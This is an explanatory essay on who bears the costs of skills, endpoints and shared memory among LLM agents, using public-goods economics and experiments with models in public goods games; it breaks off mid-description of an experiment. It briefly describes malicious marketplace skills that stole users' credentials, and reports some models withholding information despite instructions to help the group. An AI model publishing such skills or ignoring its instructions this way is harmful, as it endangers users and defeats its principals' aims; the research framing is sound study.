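# Shared costs and benefits of exposed capabilities in multi-agent AI systems

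## What is an exposed capability, and what does it cost?

Software agents built on language models increasingly rely on tools, written instructions, data and running services made by other agents or those agents' owners. Making these things and keeping them available both have costs, and the people who bear those costs are often not the people who benefit. Economists have studied this mismatch for decades in public goods and shared resources, and biologists have found versions of it in microbes whose useful secretions drift to their neighbours.

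Suppose an agent has to look up prices on a shopping site that offers no official interface for programs. The site's pages still fetch their data from internal addresses, called endpoints, which a program can call directly once it knows where they are. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that finds these endpoints and shares them between agents. The first agent to visit the site opens a browser while Unbrowse records the network traffic. Unbrowse removes advertising and analytics requests, infers which of the rest carry the data and which parameters they take, and packages the result as a small folder of documentation and client code. The folder goes to a shared marketplace, while login details stay on the agent's machine. The next agent that needs prices from that site can load the folder instead of opening a browser.

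On 20 sites new to the system, the first visit took a median of 8.2 seconds, and later calls took 0.64 seconds. Tham and colleagues estimate that working out a route costs $0.10 to $0.53, while installing one that someone else has already worked out costs $0.005 to $0.02. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse, the sample is small, and the paper describes the cost figures as illustrative. It is still plausible that one agent does the slow, expensive work once and every later agent gets the result for almost nothing.

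What that first agent put on the marketplace is an *exposed capability*: a function, resource or piece of knowledge that one agent holds and that others can call, copy or draw on. The exposure may be deliberate or it may be a leak. (The shopping site is exposing a capability too, and probably nobody there decided to.)

"Exposed capability" is not a standard term. *Capability Internet* (2026), a proposal for a network of agents, has a close definition. It describes a capability as an operation or action "exposed by a provider", which fits a service one can call better than a text one can copy. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) uses "capability" for a service that an agent advertises and "skill" for the implementation behind it, which other agents cannot see. In other work, however, a skill is the thing people publish. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts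 at least six structurally different things that current papers call skills, from program code to learned adjustments of a model's weights.

### Agents, tools, skills and where they live

An agent, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe it, is a language model equipped with abilities such as planning, memory and tool use, so that it can act on an environment as well as produce text. A tool interface is the channel through which it calls outside software. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such channels, a server lists its tools with a name and an input format for each, and the model picks one and calls it. (The same specification uses "capability" for a feature that a server declares it supports, which is yet another sense.)

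A skill is a reusable package of instructions or code that an agent can load to perform a kind of task. In the open Agent Skills format, it is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it reads the full instructions when a task matches. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format in October, and the company released it as an open standard in December. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, whereas a skill also includes the know-how for a sequence of steps, including when to begin and when to stop.

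A skill registry is a searchable catalogue in which agents or people find and publish skills. *SkillFab* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where an agent searches the registry first. If the agent finds nothing suitable, the missing skill becomes an open request, somebody builds it, and a maintainer reviews it before it enters the catalogue. Shared memory is a store that several agents can read from and write to, such as a common workspace where one agent leaves intermediate results for the next.

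### Which kind of good is it?

Most of what follows depends on two properties of goods. A good is *rival* if one agent's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if the provider can keep out non-payers at a reasonable cost. The standard table below classifies goods by both properties. The first example in each cell is an everyday one from *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report on whether AI systems can count as public goods, and the second is the agent equivalent.

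| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | *Private good*: food, clothing; a private cache of results on an agent's own machine | *Common-pool resource*: fish stocks, groundwater; an open endpoint with limited processor time |
| **Non-rival** | *Club good*: streaming services, cinemas; a paid endpoint with capacity to spare | *Public good*: street lighting, knowledge; the text of a published skill |

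Overuse is a threat only in the common-pool cell. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an allocation of computing power among the resources that a group of AI users might pool, and each user's draw on such a pool leaves less for the others. A published text, such as a SKILL.md file, is not depleted however many agents load it.

Some of these classifications hold only under certain conditions. A paid endpoint is non-rival while it has spare capacity, but once requests start to queue, each caller slows down the others. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to rate-limit tool calls, presumably partly for this reason. The cache's contents are information that anyone who obtained them could copy without loss, but the storage and processor time of the machine that holds them are rival.

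Excludability depends a good deal on how the provider delivers the skill. The same skill is a public good in an open repository and something like a club good behind a subscription. *SkillCODER* (2026), a paper on tracing illicit copies of skills, reports prices from $50 to over $5,000 a month for individual agent capabilities. But buyers need a readable, editable copy, which they can pass on, and once a copy leaks the provider can no longer reliably exclude people. A hosted service doesn't have this problem, since the provider can stop responding to requests.

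One capability tends to contain several goods, so it usually doesn't belong in a single cell. The Unbrowse skill's documentation, for example, can be copied freely, but the index that lets agents find it runs on somebody's servers, and every search uses a little of their capacity. The endpoint it describes belongs to the shopping site, which has finite capacity and may not want the traffic. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) draws a more general contrast between networks of agents and older file-sharing networks. A file is static, and a downloader can check that the copy is exact, whereas an agent that offers to do something is offering computation, energy and paid services. Its offer can lapse when its battery runs low or its owner changes a policy.

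Copying a skill's text may also leave some of its value behind. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a system in which an agent keeps a file of lessons next to each skill, but that file is deliberately left out when the skill is shared. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 public SKILL.md files, lists more ordinary obstacles that can make a copied skill take work to use, such as vague descriptions and assumptions about the author's own computer.

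Prompt space is also scarce. Installing a skill normally adds its description to the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives with every message. In *@skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that each skill's description takes up 50 to 280 tokens (word fragments), and they argue that an agent can reliably choose among fewer than a hundred such descriptions. They counted 56,804 public skills in July 2026. Skill authors respond by adding instructions about when to trigger their skills, which takes up more space. So although a skill's text is non-rival, prompt space is rival, and skill authors compete for it. The limit of a hundred is the paper's own estimate, and the paper promotes a delivery method that avoids installation, so the size of the shortage is open to question, though it seems hard to dispute that some shortage exists.

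### Production, serving and exposure cost

*Production cost* is the cost of creating a capability once. By default, it falls on whoever runs the agent that does the work. Tham and colleagues estimate that working out a route costs $0.02 to $0.05 for running the browser, $0.04 to $0.35 for the model's reasoning, and $0.04 to $0.13 for failures and retries. The total also limits what the discoverer can charge, since no sensible agent would pay more for a route than it would spend finding one on its own.

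Good skills probably take more to produce than those figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues report results from a benchmark in which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. If that result holds up, writing a skill takes less effort than the checking that makes it worth loading, and an agent that publishes its skills unchecked shares little of value.

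Skills also need upkeep. Websites change without notice, and a skill that describes last month's interface may be worse than none. The cost of upkeep grows with time and with changes in the world, whether or not anybody uses the skill, so it is easiest to treat it as a recurring production cost.

*Serving cost* is the computation, bandwidth or attention that each further use takes from the provider. It differs from rivalry, which is the effect of one user's consumption on other users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes rivalry from "joint supply", which means that an extra user costs the supplier nothing. A paid endpoint with spare capacity is non-rival, but every call still adds to the provider's computing bill. A skill text costs its author almost nothing to serve, though the host pays for storage and the reader gives up prompt space.

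The shopping site is in a stranger position, since it serves requests for a skill that it did not write. Unbrowse lets site owners register and charge $0.001 to $0.01 per call, but a site that has not registered collects nothing. Tham and colleagues point out that such calls are typically cheaper to serve than full pages, which is fair as far as it goes, but cheap calls may also mean many more of them. Each agent's local installation also retests safe endpoints every six hours, so part of the upkeep of the skill arrives at the site as extra traffic. (Measured burdens on websites and on volunteer maintainers vary a great deal.)

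*Exposure cost* is what the provider or outsiders lose because others can use the capability. The clearest example is competition. A firm may put expert knowledge and proprietary data into a skill, and *SkillCODER* describes how a rival who obtains a copy can build a competing service from it. The firm can still use the skill, because the text is non-rival, but it loses the income it expected from being the only one to have it.

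The other costs come from attack and misuse. A server that accepts calls from strangers has to check their inputs and permissions, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) remarks that exposing capabilities is easy to standardize "but trust is not". An open registry is also exposed, because attackers can publish to it as easily as anyone else. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole credentials, harming users who had done nothing except load a skill. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* cites an analysis that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108, or about 0.4%. Although that rate is low, legitimate skills now need checking too, and someone has to bear that cost.

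### Free riding, and having nothing to ride on

Free riding means benefiting from a good without contributing to its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names three conditions that encourage it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing probably costs a member more than it returns to that member, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The incentive not to contribute can lead some members to use the good without helping to produce it, so the group gets less of it than would be worthwhile. It can also lead to nobody producing the good at all, which is still a free rider problem even though there are no free riders, since there is no good for anyone to use.

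Among agents, free riding is easier to detect than duplicated work. A skill registry with many downloads and few authors looks like free riding, and both figures are easy to count. When a thousand agents each work out the same interface from scratch and share nothing, download statistics don't show the duplication, though it may well waste more effort than free riding does.

Nor does every unpaid use signal a problem. Tham and colleagues estimate that for popular routes the extra effort of discovery pays for itself after three to five later uses. An agent that expects to visit the shopping site daily therefore has reason enough to work out the route, and if others copy the result afterwards, production was never in danger. An agent that will visit once has no such reason. The same skill can meet the second of the three conditions for one agent and fail it for another. (Why the incentive falls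 short of what the group would want, and by how much, takes some algebra.)

Free riding can also occur outside the public-good corner of the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tax-funded health care, where treatment is both rival and excludable but people still have an incentive to dodge the tax. A pool of processor time that several agents' owners fund together could have the same problem.

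### One owner or several

When the agents all belong to one owner, that owner bears the whole production cost and collects the whole benefit, so it makes no difference which agent did the work. Two agents may still solve the same problem because neither knew about the other, or fifty may call one endpoint at once and bring it down, but these are failures of information or planning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* on multi-agent risks (2025) calls this *miscoordination*, a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, and distinguishes it from *conflict*, where the goals themselves differ. A better registry or a scheduler can fix miscoordination without any payments between agents.

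Agents refuse to contribute, haggle over a price or copy a skill to undercut its author only when they have different owners, or at least different interests. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between most multi-agent software, which coordinates known agents inside one trusted organisation, and open networks, where independently operated agents may overstate what they can do, return low-effort work or free-ride.

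Common ownership doesn't guarantee shared interests, though. If a company gives each of its agents a separate budget and scores each only on its own tasks, an agent that uses tokens to document an interface for the others will score worse, and any process that selects or trains agents on those scores will favour the ones that don't. The company has then created a free rider problem among its own agents. Common ownership also doesn't reduce the load on outsiders such as the shopping site, which gets the same requests whether the agents calling it belong to one firm or to a hundred.

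## Why might agents produce too little of what others can use for free?

Suppose ten agents with ten different owners would each save $2 by using a skill that costs $8 to write. The skill would save the group $20, so somebody should write it. But the agent that writes it spends $8 to save itself $2, so an agent that considers only its own costs and benefits will leave the job to another. If all ten do this, the group forgoes a net gain of $12.

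### One agent's benefit and everyone's

Economists call the rule for when a group should produce a public good *Samuelson's condition*. Paul Samuelson set out the theory in 1954, in a paper that ran to just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes. For a good that a group either produces or doesn't, the condition is

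b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N > c

where each b is the most that one agent would pay to have the good, and c is the cost of producing it. If the benefits add up to more than the cost, the group can split the cost so that every agent pays less than the good is worth to it. If they add up to less, any split that covers the cost leaves at least one agent paying more than it gets. The benefits add up because all the agents use the same good. With a sandwich, only the person who eats it benefits, so only that person's benefit counts.

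An agent acting alone produces the good only if its own benefit exceeds c, regardless of the benefit to others. So when the agents' total benefit is above c but each agent's own benefit is below it, no agent will produce the good, even though the group would be better off with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes two people, Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for the station alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not paying. He gets 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and zero instead of −50 if she doesn't. Sally is in the same position, so neither pays and they end up without a station. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a choice that is best for it whatever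 the others do, but all are worse off if everyone makes that choice than if no one does.

For many capabilities, agents must also decide how much to produce. They might test a skill for an hour or for a week. By Samuelson's condition, the group should keep producing until the total that all users would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* give an example in which two people each value Y units of a public good at √Y, and each unit costs 1. A little more of the good is worth 1/(2√Y) per unit to each person and 1/√Y per unit to both together. This joint value equals the cost at Y = 1, so they should buy 1 unit. A person deciding alone stops at Y = 1/4, where 1/(2√Y) equals 1. The other person has no reason to buy more, because any more would be worth less to them than it costs.

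At that point, the two together would still give 2 per unit for something that costs 1. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), another set of lecture notes, arrives at the same ratio for two households that both contribute voluntarily. The gap widens quickly with more users. With ten people in the square-root example, the right amount is 25 units, but each person acting alone still stops at a quarter of a unit, so the group gets a hundredth of what it should have. (The exact fraction depends on the square root, of course. The direction doesn't.)

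### The linear public goods game

Experimenters often study this conflict with the *linear public goods game*. Each of N agents starts with an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all N, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = endowment − contribution + (r/N) × total contributions

When an agent puts one unit into the pool, each member, including the giver, receives r/N, the *marginal per-capita return*. If r is less than N, the giver gets back less than it put in. The group receives r in total, so it gains if r is more than 1. The dilemma therefore exists when 1 < r < N. This is Samuelson's condition applied to one unit at a time, where the summed benefit is r and the cost is 1, but each agent considers only its own benefit, r/N.

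Take ten agents with r = 5 and an endowment of 20 each, so that the marginal per-capita return is 0.5.

| What the ten agents do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 100 | n/a |
| Nine give 20, one gives nothing | 90 | 110 |
| One gives 20, nine give nothing | 10 | 30 |
| None gives anything | n/a | 20 |

An agent that keeps its 20 always ends up 10 better off than if it had given, whether the comparison is 110 with 100 or 20 with 10. Its contribution would have brought the other nine agents 10 each, or 90 in total. Purely self-interested agents who play once will all give nothing and end with 20. If they had all contributed, each would have gained 80, which agrees with the formula in EvoLudo's *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, a wiki page on such games: the gain is (r − 1) times the contribution. (Whether language models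 play like this is an empirical question.)

The game models a skill poorly in one respect, because it splits the pool. If r stays at 5 and the group grows from 10 to 100, the return on a contributed unit falls from 0.5 to 0.05, since a fixed amount is divided among more people. That assumption is right for money or processor time, but a skill's text is close to a pure public good, which Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* defines as a good that serves everyone with a single unit.

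A model of a copyable good should hold the return to each user fixed, say at 0.5, and let r grow with the group. A contributor then loses 0.5 on every unit however many agents there are, while the benefit to the others rises from 4.5 per unit in a group of 10 to 49.5 in a group of 100. More users don't make the producer less willing to produce, but the others lose more when it doesn't. When an experiment finds that contributions fall in larger groups, the reason may be that the experimenter held r fixed.

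Hosted services are different because the producer pays for each use. If a service is worth b to the agent that runs it, costs c to build and costs s for each of the N − 1 other users, the agent's net gain is b − c − s(N − 1), which shrinks as the service becomes popular. An agent can therefore have good reason to build a free endpoint and then switch it off some months later, when more agents are using it.

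### When one copy is enough

Skills often don't add up the way contributions to a pool do. Once one agent has worked out and written up how to query a shopping site, a second write-up helps nobody. Economists call a good *best-shot* when one producer's copy is enough for everyone.

The incentives also change if the good is worth more to each agent than it costs to make. Suppose Bob and Sally's radio station costs 75 instead of 150. Bob would still prefer that Sally pay, but he would now rather pay for it alone than go without, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the situation in 1985 and named it the *volunteer's dilemma*.

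*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) gives the payoffs for N players. A player that produces gets b − c. A player that doesn't produce gets b if somebody else does, and 0 if nobody does. There are N equilibria (sets of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone) in which exactly one player produces. Any of these would suit the group well, but the players need some way to settle which of them produces. Identical agents that decide at the same time without communicating have no way to do this, so the usual prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent produces with the same probability p.

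Finding p takes a few lines. An agent is willing to leave its choice to chance only if producing and waiting pay the same on average. Producing pays b − c for certain. Waiting pays b if at least one of the other N − 1 agents produces, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). So

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, and hence p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody produces if all N agents wait, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

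If producing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each agent, so that c/b = 0.2, the formulas give the following.

| Number of agents | Chance that a given agent produces | Chance that nobody produces | Chance that exactly one does | Average number of producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 32% | 1.6 |

In a larger group, each agent does less, and the group as a whole is also more likely to fail, even though it has more members who could do the job and needs only one. This happens because waiting has to stay as attractive as producing, so the chance that none of the *other* agents produces stays at 20% whatever the group size. In a group of two, the agent's own 80% chance of producing cuts the risk of failure to 4%, but in a group of a hundred, its own chance is too small to reduce the risk much below 20%.

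Agents also duplicate effort in groups of every size. In the group of ten, there is about a 50% chance that two or more agents make the same thing.

Suppose b is $10, c is $2 and there are ten agents. If exactly one agent produces, the group's net gain is $98. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent gains $8 on average whether it produces or waits, so the group averages $80. The group would get the same $80 if every agent wrote its own copy and shared nothing, so being able to share brings no net benefit. About $16.40 of the $18 loss comes from the times when nobody produces, and the other $1.60 from surplus copies. With only two agents, the loss is $2, and surplus copies account for more than half of it.

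Human subjects only partly follow this prediction. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), people volunteered less in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. In equilibrium, fewer than 1% of people in the groups of about 100 would volunteer, but 21% did at the lower cost and 18% at the higher, so roughly twenty people paid when one would have been enough. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. She had only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the individual rates are stronger evidence than the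 finding that every large group had a volunteer.

For people in large groups, the main waste seems to be duplication. Whether the same will hold for software agents depends on why people over-volunteer. Goeree and colleagues attribute their results to noise in people's choices. In a large group, even a little noise makes it very likely that somebody will produce. If each of a hundred agents independently has a 5% chance of producing for no good reason, at least one will produce more than 99% of the time.

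Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, offer a different explanation, that some people want to be the one who does the good deed. In their experiment, everyone in a group except one unlucky member received $10, and a volunteer could give up $1 or $4 so that the unlucky member would get the rest of the $10. Only the first volunteer paid, so someone who volunteered at the first possible instant presumably wanted to be the one paying. They estimate that 15% to 36% of subjects were of this type. The share was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and highest when it cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donor's name. They suggest that such people help to explain Wikipedia and Linux, which has had more than 12,000 unpaid programmers. Even if only 15% of people are of this type, a random group of twenty has a 96% chance of including at least one.

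A software agent will have this disposition only if its training or its owner supplies it. Some owners do like publishing things, and because one copy is enough, a skill registry may need only a few of them. But the calculations above assume that agents choose independently. Ten agents running on the same model with the same instructions might well make the same choice, so the group would get either ten copies or none.

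Letting agents see what others have done removes the duplication, but it can introduce delay. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to invest, and the round ended as soon as someone did. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments. A claim system, where an agent announces that it is taking a job before it starts, would also avoid duplication, but some agent still has to make the first claim.

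Another possibility is to make the good's absence more damaging. *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, a biological treatment of the game, points out that this makes a group more likely to get the good. Under the formula, if the good becomes worth twice as much to each of ten agents, so that c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance that nobody produces it falls from 17% to about 8%.

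### Paying for information that others can use

Information is a natural example of a good that one agent pays for and others then use. The preprint *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a simulated population of 100 that forms random groups of eight. Each member has an endowment of 1 and can spend 0.1 of it on a joint effort to avert a disaster. If enough members contribute, the disaster doesn't happen. Otherwise each member loses its endowment with some probability, which is the level of risk. Nobody knows in advance how many contributors are enough, but a member can pay 0.01 to find out. Members tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally try another at random, rather than planning ahead.

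In the version with sharing, a buyer's information reaches its whole group. Buyers pay for it and contribute if the group needs at least four contributors. Information free riders follow the same rule when somebody else in the group has bought the information, and contribute nothing when nobody has. (The population can also contain members who always contribute, members who never do, and members who buy information but never contribute.)

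Buyers and information free riders coexist in the long run. Sharing also lets groups start cooperating at lower levels of risk, because one informed member can coordinate everyone who follows the rule. Below the level of risk at which cooperation takes off, buyers earn less than the free riders who use their information. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compare this to a volunteer's dilemma, since each member would prefer that somebody else bought. Above that level, buyers earn more, because their group always has the information. A free rider sometimes lands in a group where nobody bought it, which leads to large losses when the risk is high. So free riding doesn't necessarily drive out producers, even when nobody pays them.

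The price of information has to be low, though. Information lets a member contribute only when its contribution will matter. Compared with always contributing, this saves at most the contribution itself, so the information is never worth more than 0.1 to the member who buys it. At a price of 0.1 in the version without sharing, few members bought it, and groups did worse than when nobody could buy it.

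When the researchers put the population on a network and let members pass information on, free riding also left the group more vulnerable to false reports. Relaying information raised group success, but in some conditions it reduced the number of buyers. The researchers then planted sources that falsely reported that no contributions were needed. Buyers weren't fooled because they knew the truth, and they passed it on to their neighbours. The false report reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% were buyers, but only 6% when more than 15% were. Checking skills for errors or malicious code may be similar, because each agent that relies on another's check means one fewer independent check.

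The simulation is only a parallel to AI agents, because its members follow very crude rules. Buyers contribute when the threshold is high, whether or not their own contribution is likely to make a difference, and nobody learns to distrust a bad source or builds a reputation. An AI agent could consider whether its contribution matters, learn which sources to distrust, and build a reputation. The coexistence of buyers and free riders is therefore probably a better guide to how agents would behave than any particular number from the simulation.

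### The same problem under a single goal

Hogg (1995) argued in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* that public-goods problems can arise even in a system designed to serve one overall goal. He considered large distributed systems in which programs make their own choices at different times, using local information that may be uncertain or out of date. He claimed that these limits on information can cause public-goods problems, as can conflicting incentives.

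Suppose one company owns all ten agents in the example of the skill that costs $8 to write and saves each agent $2, and has told each of them to save the company money. An agent that can see only its own tasks will estimate the skill's value at $2 and decide against writing it. Because it doesn't know about the other $18, the company loses $12, the same amount that ten selfish agents would lose. Delayed information can also lead agents to duplicate work or leave it undone. If the company's registry updates once a day, ten agents may notice the same gap in the morning and all fill it by the afternoon. If the registry still lists a job as taken after the agent doing it has crashed, all the others may wait.

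The volunteer's dilemma helps estimate how much of the loss comes only from agents not knowing what the others will do. Take the ten agents with b = $10 and c = $2 again, but let each of them care about the group's total. They still choose simultaneously and can't communicate. The probability of producing that maximises the group's total satisfies (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/(N × b), which gives p of about 35%. Nobody produces only 1.3% of the time, but on average 3.5 agents do the work, because each extra copy costs the group $2, while having none would lose it $100 in benefits. The group's expected gain is about $92, compared with $80 for selfish agents and $98 for agents who could agree on a single producer. In this example, roughly two-thirds of the $18 loss comes from selfishness, and the remaining third would occur even if every agent were perfectly cooperative.

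This makes the contrast between miscoordination and conflict slightly less clear, because someone who sees only that a useful skill is missing can't tell which of the two caused it.

### When the dilemma disappears

The simplest escape is for one agent to want the good badly enough to pay for it alone. In the linear game this means a marginal per-capita return of at least 1. For a skill, it means an agent whose own benefit exceeds the cost and who doesn't expect anyone else to do the work. A single heavy user among many light ones is the best case, because everybody can see who will end up doing it. Ten equally heavy users are back in the volunteer's dilemma. (Some microbes that release useful substances keep part of the product for themselves, which also gives the producer a private benefit.)

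Whether someone does best by not contributing to a good can depend on how much others already provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding gives the example of policing. When millions of people pay for a police service, each of them may do best by not paying. If there were no police, the same person might do best by joining a local patrol. Likewise, an agent might contribute nothing to a well-stocked registry but write the first skill in an empty one.

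A producer that benefits greatly from its own work will make something, but it may still make too little. In the square-root example, one person acting selfishly supplied a quarter of a unit, although the two people together would have wanted a whole one. Similarly, an agent that makes a skill for its own heavy use will probably test it on its own cases and skip the documentation that only others would need.

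A single owner of all the agents can also avoid underproduction if it weighs its own costs and benefits, because it is then already applying Samuelson's condition. Hogg's argument applies here, so the owner also has to know the benefits, or at least give its agents a way to discover them.

The dilemma also disappears when the producer gains enough from being copied. A company that sells a database has a reason to publish a skill for using it, since every agent that loads the skill may bring in a customer. Recognition can also reward the producer, as it seems to have done for the cheap donations in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment. If each of nine adopters is worth a to the author, the author's gain becomes b − c + 9a. The $8 skill that saves its author only $2 is then worth writing if a is more than 67 cents. Prices and exchange contracts are meant to create such a return where it doesn't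 arise by itself.

The return can also be negative if the adopters are competitors. Suppose one of the ten agents is a heavy user that would save $10 with the skill, while the other nine would still save $2 each. Suppose also that each competitor that copies the skill costs the heavy user's owner 10 cents in lost business. The agent writes the skill, because the $10 saving exceeds the $8 cost of writing it, and then keeps it private. Keeping it private saves the owner 90 cents but deprives the other nine of $18 in savings.

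## What do language-model agents do when others can use their work?

An agent that considers only its own payoff contributes nothing in the linear public goods game. Language models usually contribute something, but the amount varies widely between models and can change with the wording of the prompt. Some models also withhold information they could share without reducing their own payoff, even when instructed to help the group.

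### Contributing when agents can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play the game for 15 rounds, with every agent in a group running on the same model. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so if all seven played together, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

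Agents began each round by choosing between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish one another, using a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Sanctioning is itself a public good, because the agent that punishes a free rider spends its own tokens, while everyone in the group gains if the free rider starts contributing. Agents could see what everyone had done in earlier rounds, but they couldn't talk, and the program changed their labels every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules without giving the agents a goal.

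The researchers compared four conventional models with three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Runs | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding choices | Choices of the group with sanctions |
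|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 1 | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 5 | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 5 | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 1 | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
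| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5 | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may impair cooperation. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. Free-riding exceeded 10% only in o1-mini and in two models that the researchers ran just once each to save money. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, but it should have contributed less if the paper's explanation is right (though the researchers ran the high setting only once). All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so some other aspect of OpenAI's training could explain the difference.

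The explanations o1-mini gave for its choices fit the paper's account. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the explanations by type, and about 28% of o1-mini's contribution decisions came with a free-riding argument, compared with 0.1% among the models whose cooperation grew over the rounds. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini gave the textbook argument that nothing would make the others contribute more, so its best move was to give nothing.

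Higher contributions didn't always leave a group better off. At high effort, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average and earned about 37 per round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned. Punishment is the likely reason, because each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

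In the 2006 human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which the design is based, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a Donor Game, in which an agent gives up resources so that another can gain more, and combined repeated play with selection between generations of agents. According to *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), cooperation in that study depended on the model, and costly punishment had mixed effects. A sanctioning rule that works for people may therefore not work the same way for agents.

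It is also unclear how much can be inferred from the agents' choice of group. As the paper describes the rules, only members of the group with sanctions receive the second 20 tokens, although the average payoffs it reports fit better with everyone receiving them. If the agents understood the rules as described, the extra tokens would be reason enough to join, so joining is little evidence of whether they would pay to enforce anything.

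To test whether the results depended on details, the researchers changed the payoffs and the wording for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, with one run per change. Llama kept contributing and o1-mini kept free-riding. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 should have made contributing more attractive, but o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. When the prompt described the same game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of choices. The researchers regard the pattern as unchanged, which is fair for the ranking of the two models. But a drop of a third would still be useful to someone writing an agent's prompt, if it holds up over more than one run.

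All these runs took place between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table. The experiment is good evidence that models can differ widely in the same game, but it shouldn't be used to predict how a reasoning model released in 2026 will behave.

### Withholding what costs nothing to share

An agent gives up almost nothing by passing on a finished skill, unlike when it contributes to a pool, so it is useful to know whether agents share under those conditions.

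Yadav and colleagues had ten agents, all running on the same model, work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets, and each agent starts with its own set. An agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends.

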